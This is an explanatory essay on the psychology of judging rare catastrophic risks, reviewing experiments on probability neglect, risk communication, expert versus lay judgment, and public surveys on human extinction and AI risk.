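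The main reason is that people stopped sampling early. The median participant pressed the buttons 15 times in total before choosing, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also influenced choices more than earlier ones, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent.

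Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and confirmed that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, although some of it remained when sampling error was close to zero. The rarest event that Hertwig and colleagues tested had a probability of 2.5%. If the probability were 1 in 1,000, someone who drew 15 times would have a 98.5% chance of never seeing the event.

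No one looking back at the record can have experienced human extinction, since only survivors can look back. In the Haifa experiment, about a fifth of participants saw the rare event at least as often as its probability implied, and their choices could offset the others' neglect of it. No group can do this for extinction, so people can learn about it only from descriptions, such as arguments, models or expert estimates.

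Experience could mislead experts more than laypeople about rare risks. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents who look it up read that number, while doctors know it too but also remember many vaccinations without seizures. An engineer who has watched thousands of AI training runs end harmlessly may be in the doctor's position. This is a guess, since these experiments had students pressing buttons, but it is a reason not to assume that familiarity with a technology makes people better at judging its worst outcomes.

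### Dread and very large numbers

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. In the standard experiment, from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people to imagine facing some chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. The median answer was $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For other participants, who imagined a $20 penalty instead, the medians were $1 and $18. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, infer that when people dread an outcome, even dramatic differences in its probability can have little effect on their response.

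Another explanation is that people can easily price a 1% chance of losing $20 by multiplying the two numbers, but a shock has no number attached. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, found that people respond less to probability whenever the outcome is not money, and argued that emotion does not account for the difference. If they are right, people need help estimating the size of the outcome, and calming them down would achieve little.

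Another part of the same paper failed to replicate. Rottenstreich and Hsee had found that most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which reran well-known psychology experiments in many countries, repeated this one with over 7,000 people and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. It did not retest the electric shock question, which is the evidence most relevant to catastrophe, but that question was hypothetical and concerned a minor pain. The experiment by Schade and colleagues is better evidence that fear can make people neglect probability, because large sums of money depended on the answers.

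Scope insensitivity is the related tendency to value harms of very different sizes almost equally. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The survey's design may partly explain why these answers were so similar. The questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the whole population, and the shares ran only from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so a respondent who cared about the survival of the species had little reason to offer more for the larger numbers. Each group also saw only one of the three numbers and could not compare it with the others. Carson (1997) reviewed similar surveys and found that most detected some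 sensitivity to scale, though answers often rose much less than the quantity did.

A panel considering extinction would face both problems, since the outcome is dreadful and the number of deaths is beyond anything in ordinary life. But its members would normally compare several hazards and policies side by side, which makes differences in size easier to notice than when a respondent sees a single number.

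### Experts and people who are good with numbers

Experts make some of these errors too. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of experienced oil executives who overweighted small probabilities in the same way as students, although the sums were hypothetical. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. Of the clinicians told that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% refused to discharge him, compared with 41% of those told that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit one.

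People who are good with numbers make fewer of the simpler errors. People sometimes prefer to draw from a bowl with 9 winning beans in 100 rather than from one with 1 in 10, because the first has more winning beans. In *Numeracy and Decision Making* (2006), Peters and colleagues found that 33% of less numerate people chose the worse bowl, against 5% of the more numerate. *Innumeracy and incentives* describes a similar experiment in which larger prizes steadily reduced irrational choices. But numerate people can also rely on numbers too much. Peters and colleagues found that the more numerate rated a bet as more attractive when it carried a tiny possible loss than when it carried none, apparently because the tiny loss made the possible win look large.

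Theil describes an insurance experiment in which most students changed their answers depending on whether the questions appeared together or one at a time, while students who had studied the economics of risk gave nearly the same answers both ways. In *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2002) found that experts judged risks less probable than non-experts did, and that worry largely explained how much action an individual wanted. Worry depended largely on the person's probability judgments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightened people ignore probability altogether.

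So specialists have an advantage when the task is arithmetic or the material is familiar, but their advantage is much less certain when they must decide how much weight to give a small probability. None of these experiments tested experts on probabilities as small as one in a million.

### Ways of presenting risk that help

Much of the difficulty comes from how the numbers are presented, which is easier to change than how people reason. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) examines problems like this one: 1% of women screened have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly gives a positive result to 9.6% of women without cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Many people say about 80%.

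The same facts are clearer as natural frequencies, which are counts of people in a single population. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or just under 8%. Across 15 such problems, 60 students answered correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. In a later study of 48 doctors, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) found that correct answers rose from 10% to 46%, so doctors also struggled with percentages despite their training. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined two decades of such experiments and found a smaller typical gain, from about 4% correct to about 24%.

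The breast cancer problem starts from a 1 in 100 chance of having the disease, and the method matters even more for rarer events. If the disease affected 1 woman in 10,000 and the test were equally good, testing a million women would produce 80 true positives and about 96,000 false ones. A woman who tested positive would have roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of having the disease. A panel that hears about a warning sign of a very rare disaster needs this kind of count, because even a fairly reliable sign will mostly produce false alarms.

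Icon arrays show a probability as a grid of small symbols with the affected ones in a different colour. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, asked people what they would pay for a car safety device that reduced their annual risk of dying in a crash, a risk of the order of 1 in 10,000. Without a picture, people showed scope insensitivity, offering about the same for a larger reduction as for a smaller one. People shown an array of 25,000 dots offered amounts roughly in proportion to the reduction. Arrays become impractical for much smaller risks, though. With dots a millimetre apart, showing a one-in-a-million chance takes a sheet a metre square, and the single coloured dot would be easy to miss.

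For probabilities that small, the usual tool is a risk ladder, a chart that places the hazard among more familiar ones. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people that the annual chance of a deadly accident at a chemical plant was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these numbers judged the plant about equally safe regardless of the number. They distinguished between the probabilities only when the researchers added fairly detailed descriptions of other accidents and their probabilities. This is one of the few experiments at the scale that matters for tail risks, and the result is mildly hopeful because people could use the numbers once they had something to compare them with.

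Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994), in *High Risk or Low*, found that people felt more threatened by a hazard when it appeared higher on a risk ladder, a chart that ranks risks by size, even when the risk itself was the same. Whoever draws the ladder therefore has some influence over people's judgments, so a panel on AI would do well to see ladders drawn by people who disagree about the danger.

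Another method is to give the chance over a long period instead of a single year, which may persuade more people to buy protection such as flood insurance. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments on this method with high stakes. A 1% annual chance of flooding becomes 26% over 30 years, and few people dismiss 26%. An annual chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 9.5% over a century. These calculations assume that the chance is the same every year, which is reasonable for a river but doubtful for AI.

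## How people perceive and prepare for real rare hazards

Outside the laboratory, people have to work out how likely a hazard is from what they have seen, heard and read. Critics who say that vivid events sway the public usually mean that people get these estimates wrong. Much of their evidence comes from one study of causes of death, and later research has changed what conclusions that study can support.

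### Estimating causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested how well Americans knew what other Americans die of. In one experiment, students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, said which cause of death in each of 106 pairs killed more people. The students were right 71% of the time on average, and the League members 77%.

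In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly deaths from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that 50,000 people a year died in motor vehicle accidents, and the other that 1,000 died by electrocution. The first group's typical estimates (geometric means, which limit the pull of a few wild answers) were often far from the truth:

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Typical estimate |
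|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

These students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, with the switch at about 800 deaths a year. They also gave higher estimates for sensational causes, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, than for less dramatic ones of similar frequency, such as asthma and diabetes.

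A bigger group would not have fixed this, because averaging cannot remove errors that people share. Once Lichtenstein and colleagues allowed for the general flattening of the estimates, the two groups of students overestimated and underestimated nearly the same causes (the correlation was 0.91). Even with 39 people's answers combined, the estimate for heart disease was 28 times too low.

Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed much of this to availability, the idea that people overestimate causes of death that come to mind easily, such as those the news covers heavily. In 184 issues of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, they found 9.6 times as many reported deaths from homicide as from suicide, with 15 times the space, although homicide killed 23% fewer Americans. The paper reported no deaths from diabetes. Warning people about the bias made little difference. The researchers showed new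 students some of the worst earlier answers and asked for better ones. Students who had read an explanation of the bias improved 54% of the answers, compared with 52% for students who had not read it.

The researchers suspected that these biases would be at least as strong for hazards without good statistics, such as recombinant DNA research. An AI catastrophe would be another such hazard.

### What later researchers found

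Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, gave the same 106 pairs to people in Germany, who chose correctly 71% of the time. The study also included pairs of cancers and pairs of infectious diseases, and across all three sets the majority was right on 83% of pairs. Most people generally chose correctly once one hazard was about ten times as common as the other. Paying participants for accuracy made no difference.

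They mainly challenged the finding that people overestimate rare hazards and underestimate common ones, arguing that random error could produce much of this pattern without any bias. For example, students with the best marks in one of two equally hard exams tend to do a little worse in the other, whichever exam came first. Each mark is partly luck, and the top marks in either exam include more than their share of good luck. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

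The same was true of estimates of deaths. When Hertwig and colleagues started from the true frequencies, people seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. When they started from people's estimates instead, the causes people thought were rare killed more than estimated, and those they thought were common killed fewer. Random error did not explain everything, since the curves from the two analyses were not mirror images. But it explained enough that "people overestimate rare risks" is a poor guide to correcting anyone's estimate.

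If the public puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, critics can't assume that figure is too high just because people exaggerate rare events, since nobody knows whether this event is rare. If estimates about AI resemble the German ones, the high ones are probably too high and the low ones too low, including those made by experts.

The evidence that people overestimate dramatic causes of death has also weakened. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) sorted the original causes into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones, and compared the American data with similar data from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media covered dramatic causes more than their frequency warranted. But only the American participants of the 1970s overestimated dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones. The combined data were five to seven times as likely if people do not overestimate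 dramatic causes in this way as if they do.

People's judgments followed how many deaths from each cause they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. They were still relying on availability, but from a much better sample than the news. Pachur concludes that people discount what they know only from the media. He compared how people ranked the causes, which can hide large errors in their numerical estimates, and he did not study how worried they were. Still, the 1978 study is not enough to prove that headlines distort the public's estimates, because the effect did not appear in Germany or Switzerland.

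This offers little reassurance about AI. Nobody has a friend who died in a global catastrophe, so people cannot judge the risk by recalling deaths among people they know, which seems to protect them from being swayed by the news. Pachur's data cannot show how well people judge risks without such cases to recall.

### Dread, the unknown and nuclear power

A person can know how many people a technology kills each year and still think that the number leaves out most of what makes it dangerous. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied this by asking League members and their husbands in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Besides giving overall judgments of risk or benefit, participants rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

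- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes immediately or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread
- how likely an accident or illness is to be fatal.

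Ratings on several of these nine scales rose and fell together. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groupings, reduced the scales to two factors. The first, "dread", combined gut-level fear with the potential to kill many people at once and the likelihood that an accident would be fatal. The second, "unknown", covered risks that were new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood. This approach became known as the psychometric paradigm.

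Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Nuclear power scored 5.28 for dread, the highest of the 30 risks, against an average of 2.84. It scored 5.97 for killing many people at once, against an average of 3.19, and participants thought it the hardest risk to control. They rated it about average for how well science understands it. AI was not on the list, but a technology that might kill everyone, including people who never agreed to its use, would presumably score near the top for dread, whatever the probability of that happening.

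The best-known comparison with experts is in *Rating the Risks* (1979), in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had four groups rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and students both ranked nuclear power first. Members of a business and professional club ranked it 8th, and 15 experts in risk assessment ranked it 20th. The experts considered X-rays riskier than the League members did, ranking them 7th rather than 22nd. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of deaths per year, compared with 0.62 for the League members and 0.50 for the students.

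Laypeople gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year of all 30 items, at about 20 for the League members. When the researchers asked about a particularly disastrous year, the League members gave a figure about 100 times higher, and over a quarter of respondents guessed 100,000 deaths or more. Laypeople were rating the risk of a rare disaster, while the experts' ratings mostly reflected what happens in a normal year.

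It is less clear whether they rated the worst possible accidents correctly. The worst nuclear accident so far, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. UN agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people, and some estimates for the whole of Europe are several times higher. These figures are all well below 100,000, but one accident does not show how bad the worst possible accident would be.

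### How good was the evidence for the experts?

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001). They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently because of their expertise, or that they judge it more accurately. The experts and the public often differed in age, sex and education as well as in knowledge, and few of the studies checked answers against known correct ones.

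The 15 experts in *Rating the Risks* included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer. All of them worked on risk, but few could have been specialists in most of the 30 items. Their ratings correlated highly with annual deaths, which shows that they knew the statistics, or at least that they took "risk" to mean deaths per year. Such statistics mostly settle how risky swimming or motorcycles are, but they help less with a hazard whose worst outcome has never happened.

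Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith, in *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), surveyed about 1,000 scientists on nuclear energy and nuclear waste and found that their views depended on their field and employer. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and scientists at universities saw greater risks than those in business or at federal laboratories. These differences may partly reflect what each group knows, since a biologist knows more about radiation in the body and an engineer more about reactors. But a citizen panel that heard only from engineers would get a different picture from one that heard only from biologists, and neither panel could tell from its witnesses' credentials that other experts saw the risks differently.

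Rowe and Wright showed that researchers had claimed more than their studies could support, but experts may still judge risks better than the public does.

### After a disaster, and before the next one

People's behaviour also shows how they judge hazards. In the usual example, many Americans stopped flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some drove instead. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (2003) that driving the length of an average flight was about 65 times as likely to kill a traveller as flying it. Disasters on the scale of the attacks would have had to happen about once a month to make flying as risky as driving.

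In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared US road deaths in the year after the September 11 attacks with those of the previous five years. He estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads because they avoided flying, roughly six times the number of victims aboard the four hijacked flights.

That number depends on the explanation being right. Su and colleagues (2009) found no unusual rise in driving nationwide, and the extra deaths they found were mainly in the Northeast, close to the attacks. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied that driving had increased most in states near New York and in states with better roads for long journeys, and that deaths had risen where driving had. In Spain, people took fewer trains after the 2004 bombings of commuter trains in Madrid, but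 López-Rousseau (2005) found no increase in road traffic or fatal accidents.

Fearing more attacks was reasonable in September 2001, since nobody knew whether others were coming. Some people erred by not comparing that fear with the danger of the alternative. A panel considering a pause in AI development would likewise need to weigh its fear against the downsides of delay.

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher tracked purchases of flood insurance after large floods across the United States. The number of policies in a flooded community rose by about 9% the year after a flood, then fell steadily to its old level over roughly nine years. In communities that stayed dry but received the same television stations as flooded ones, purchases rose by about a third as much.

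Some of the increase in insurance purchases after a flood may be sensible, even though it looks like a reaction to a vivid event. Suppose a household thinks its annual chance of a flood is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, for an average of 1.5%. A flood is twice as likely if the higher figure is correct, so after one occurs the household should favour that figure by 2 to 1 and raise its estimate to about 1.67%. If nine dry years follow, the estimate should fall only to about 1.65%, because a dry year is nearly as likely under either figure. A household that remembered everything would therefore keep almost all of its extra concern. Gallagher found that purchases fit a model in which people learn from floods but forget them, or never knew about earlier ones.

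The later decline is therefore harder to defend than the first reaction. People moving house explains only part of it, since Michel-Kerjan and colleagues (2012) found that households typically kept flood insurance for two to four years but stayed in their homes for seven years on average.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in US counties with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. A government that wants votes therefore has little reason to spend on preparation, even though it does more good than relief.

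Voters may not have known about the preparation. People notice a relief cheque, but not a flood that a stronger levee prevented. If so, a briefing could help, since it is not hard to understand that spending a dollar now can save fifteen later. The officials who set the budgets share the blame, because they had access to engineers and damage estimates that most voters never saw.

Vivid disasters can make people worry too much afterward, but people also worry too little during the long quiet periods between disasters, which make up most of the time for rare hazards. Participants in the button-pressing experiments on learning showed the same neglect. If concern depends on memorable events, people probably worry too little about most hazards that have never happened.

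### Should regulators listen to public fear?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein judges the public most harshly. In 2002 he asked whether people know which risks cause many deaths and which cause few, and answered: "They do not. In fact, they make huge blunders." Hertwig and colleagues quote this as typical of how writers had come to use the causes-of-death study. In *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that specialists, partly shielded from waves of public alarm, should compare the costs and benefits of regulation. He thinks governments should respect the public's values but not act on its factual mistakes.

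"Huge blunders" fairly describes the estimates in the table above, but not the rankings, since most people knew which of two causes was more common when the gap was large. Regulators need the numbers, so Sunstein is plainly right that, for hazards with good statistics, nobody should set policy by asking the public to guess them. His critics tend to miss that flood insurance and disaster spending also support him. An agency with some protection from public opinion could keep spending on levees after voters had lost interest. His proposal is weaker where there are no statistics, because it depends on specialists knowing the facts that the public gets wrong, and Rowe and Wright found little evidence that they do, even for ordinary hazards.

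Paul Slovic, who worked on both the causes-of-death study and the psychometric ones, interprets the public's answers more generously. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes the public's idea of risk as richer than the experts'. On this view, someone who rates nuclear power as riskier than its death count suggests may be giving weight to real features, such as whether people chose the risk and how many it could kill at once. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) adds that well-intended policies may fail if regulators do not understand how people think about hazards.

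The low estimates for nuclear deaths in a normal year are good evidence for Slovic, because they show that fear of nuclear power did not come from a mistake about the annual toll. The ratings are also fairly stable. Fox-Glassman and Weber found a correlation of 0.83 between the order of perceived risks in 1978 and in 2013. Headlines may have changed some ratings, but they had little effect on the overall order. Participants in 2013 thought private flying, handguns and skiing much more likely to kill many people at once than the 1978 group had, and Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that they were thinking of a recent plane crash, a mass shooting and two avalanches.

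People's richer view of risk can still contain factual mistakes, because some of the nine scales mix facts with values. Whether a reactor could kill 100,000 people is a factual question, and people who overestimate the number are wrong about it even if they are right to care about large disasters. The ratings are also a poor guide to what people want done. In 1978, participants wanted the largest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but in 2013 that relationship had almost disappeared. Participants rated handguns the most dangerous item but were content on average with the current level of risk, although that average may hide people who wanted opposite things. They wanted motor vehicles to be about five to eight times safer. A panel deciding how much risk to accept should therefore be asked that question directly, because the answer cannot be inferred from its members' ratings of dread.

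Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people form beliefs about risk, thinks both accounts leave out group loyalty. He argues that people tend to adopt the beliefs about danger that fit their group's values, because disagreeing with friends can hurt them socially, while being wrong about the climate does them almost no harm as individuals. In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults how serious a risk climate change was. People who knew more science and were better with numbers disagreed more with one another, the opposite of what we would expect if disagreement came from ignorance. The more knowledgeable were slightly more worried among people with egalitarian and communal values, but less worried among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism.

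That survey could not show that skill with numbers caused the division, since knowledgeable people may also follow politics more closely and hear more partisan arguments. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) therefore ran an experiment, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, in which 1,111 adults interpreted a table of results. Some were told the table was about a skin cream, and others that the same numbers were about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Numerate people did better on the skin cream version whatever the result, but on the handgun version they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. A replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) also found that politics affected people's answers, but found no clear evidence that the effect was stronger among the numerate, so that part of Kahan's claim is less secure.

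Kahan's theory explains little about people's errors in judging causes of death. League members and students made very similar errors, and causes such as botulism are not politically divisive. The theory could, however, explain some of the stability in risk rankings that seems to support Slovic. Fischhoff and colleagues' League members were generally liberal, and 52% of the 2013 participants were Democrats, compared with 31% of the country. Nuclear power may have stayed near the top of the list partly because both samples leaned the same way on a politically divisive technology.

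If AI has become a marker of political identity, giving panel members more information and better training with numbers could make them disagree more. Otherwise, their mistakes are more likely to resemble those about floods and diabetes, which people of different backgrounds shared, so a panel could agree easily and still be wrong.

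## Surveys on human extinction and AI risk

Survey researchers have asked people how likely humanity is to die out. In one survey, the typical answer was 1 in 20 when researchers asked the question one way and 1 in 15 million when they asked the same people another way.

### One group, two answers

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments, estimated the chances of various global catastrophes. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The graduates' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for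 the experts. The graduates' median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, the institute showed the graduates the odds of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each catastrophe. Their median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

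The first estimate had fallen by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. In a population of eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. In the earlier example of a delayed technology, the delay would be clearly worthwhile if the 5% figure were right and a terrible mistake if the 1 in 15 million figure were right.

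It is hard to say what caused the change, because the institute altered the response scale and added the examples at the same time. A percentage scale may push people towards whole numbers, and people mostly see odds such as "one in a million" in descriptions of very rare events. The examples may also have acted as anchors, numbers that pull later estimates towards them. Both new medians were within a factor of three of the odds of a newborn becoming president. Separating the two causes would take four groups, each given a different combination of percentages or odds, with or without examples.

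The institute did not try the second method on the experts or the superforecasters. One of its employees, in a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This is plausible but untested. If the effect on experts were a thousand times smaller, their estimates would still change by a factor of 750. The result is a good reason to distrust the graduates' estimates, but it does not show that the experts' estimates are more reliable.

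The graduates' view of AI relative to other dangers changed much less. Their median for AI was 40% of their median for all extinction in the first survey and 50% in the second. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals think.)

### Do the answers fit together?

The graduates also predicted the year in which humanity would die out, which allows a check on their other answers. Their median was the year 2500, according to Williams, who wrote up these results with the institute. Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same every year. If the chance of extinction within T years is p, the time by which extinction becomes as likely as not is

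$$t = T\,\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

From 2022 to 2100 is 78 years. If p is 5%, t is a little over 1,000 years, which puts the median near the year 3075. If p is 1 in 15 million, t is about 800 million years. The graduates' own median date was 2500, which was 478 years away. Their percentage answer implies a time about twice that long, and their odds answer implies one about 1.7 million times that long. A median of 2500 implies a chance of about 11% by 2100.

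To reconcile the odds answer with the year 2500, a respondent would have to believe that the risk changes over time, with the rest of this century almost perfectly safe and the next four hundred years carrying an even chance of extinction. Group medians can also be inconsistent even when every individual is consistent, because the person who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to another.

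This check supports the percentages only weakly. People asked for a year tend to name dates on the scale of recorded history, just as people given a percentage scale tend to choose whole numbers. The two answers may agree because both formats lead people to give numbers of an everyday size.

The graduates' median prediction was that 9 billion people would be born from 2023 onwards, which fits neither answer. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, the world would reach that total in roughly 70 years, so humanity would end before 2100, which the graduates gave only a 5% chance. Extinction in 2500 would mean about 62 billion births at the same rate. Williams notes that 9 billion looks too low even if birth rates fall a lot. Some respondents may have confused the number of future births with the size of the world's population, but the institute did not ask for their reasons.

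### Other surveys that asked for a number

In July 2018, an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose supporters often work on existential risk, ran an online survey of 395 Americans. Respondents typed in a percentage for the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, and the medians were 1%, 5% and 20%. These answers are quite consistent, since a constant risk of 5% a century gives 23% over five centuries, and the lower figure for the first 50 years would make sense if people expect the danger to grow. But each person answered all three questions and could keep the answers in proportion, and people who are consistent within one format can still give very different answers in another.

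About a third of these respondents typed 0% for the next 50 years, and only 5% gave an answer between 0% and 1%. That helps explain why two online samples gave very different medians when Spencer Greenberg asked them the same question in 2017. Each sample had more than 200 people, and he offered them a list of 18 probabilities, six below 1%. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million, in the other, a 100,000-fold difference despite identical wording.

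A median can change sharply when a group splits almost evenly between two very different answers. If 51 people out of 101 say 1% and the other 50 say 1 in 10 million, the median is 1%. If one of the 51 switches, it falls to 1 in 10 million. So although a few extreme answers have little effect on the median, it is unreliable when people split evenly between "essentially zero" and "a few per cent". People who bid for insurance against rare losses split in a similar way. Reports of a typical public estimate of extinction risk should therefore also show the full spread of answers.

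The Americans in the 2018 survey also rated their confidence in their estimates from 0 to 100. For the 50-year question, the median rating was 80 and the most common was 100. Yet 49 of them volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

Labels on a scale can also shift answers. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reported a 2013 survey of 2,073 people in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. The lowest possible answer was 1 in 100, labelled "no chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "slight possibility". Someone who thought extinction was slightly possible would therefore give an estimate of 20%. In that survey, 24% of people put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more, compared with 13% of the Americans who typed in their own number.

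Even two surveys that both use percentages can produce different results. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, mention an earlier American survey by their think tank, Rethink Priorities, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. That median is more than seven times the graduates' 2%. The difference may come from the people sampled or from the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. In another American survey from 2023, Rethink Priorities offered words instead of numbers as answers, and 46% of respondents chose "not at all likely" for extinction from AI within 50 years.

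### Which dangers people name

People give much steadier answers about which dangers are most serious. Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They compared the results with a 2023 YouGov survey that let people pick up to three causes from a list.

| Cause | Wrote it down unprompted, 2024 | Picked it from a list, 2023 |
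|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Climate change and nuclear war swap ranks between the two methods, partly because Elsey and Moss counted war in general separately. When they combined all kinds of war and weapons of mass destruction, 75% of people had named at least one, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems. AI ranks last of the five under both methods. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to choose the single most likely cause from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

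Later surveys found a similar order. In August 2025, 55% of Americans picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic (YouGov, 2025). In another YouGov survey of several Western countries, 53% to 65% picked nuclear war and only 9% to 16% picked AI. All these surveys predate the AI incidents of July 2026, so AI may rank higher now.

Twice as many Britons chose AI from a list as named it unprompted. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may find the idea plausible only once they read it, or may think of it themselves but fear looking silly if they mention it. Many people evidently worry about AI even though they rank it below nuclear war. When YouGov asked British adults about AI alone, 75% were concerned that it could eventually threaten humanity.

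A steady ranking can still be wrong, as when students in the 1970s agreed closely about which causes of death were common but made the same mistakes. Even so, the ranking does give a panel a starting point that does not depend on the response scale.

### Concern before and after the incidents of 2026

Events since July 2026 should be a good test of whether vivid news sways the public. The best version would compare answers to the same question just before and just after the attack on Hugging Face. YouGov comes closest, because it has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), 36% a year later (reported by MarketingProfs), and 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). Given a margin of error of about four points,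 that series is nearly flat.

In September 2026 the company published *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, a comparison by political outlook. Concern had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but had gone from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Because the two readings are three years apart, we cannot attribute the whole rise to the summer's incidents. The lack of a rise among conservatives also suggests that frightening headlines do not affect everyone alike.

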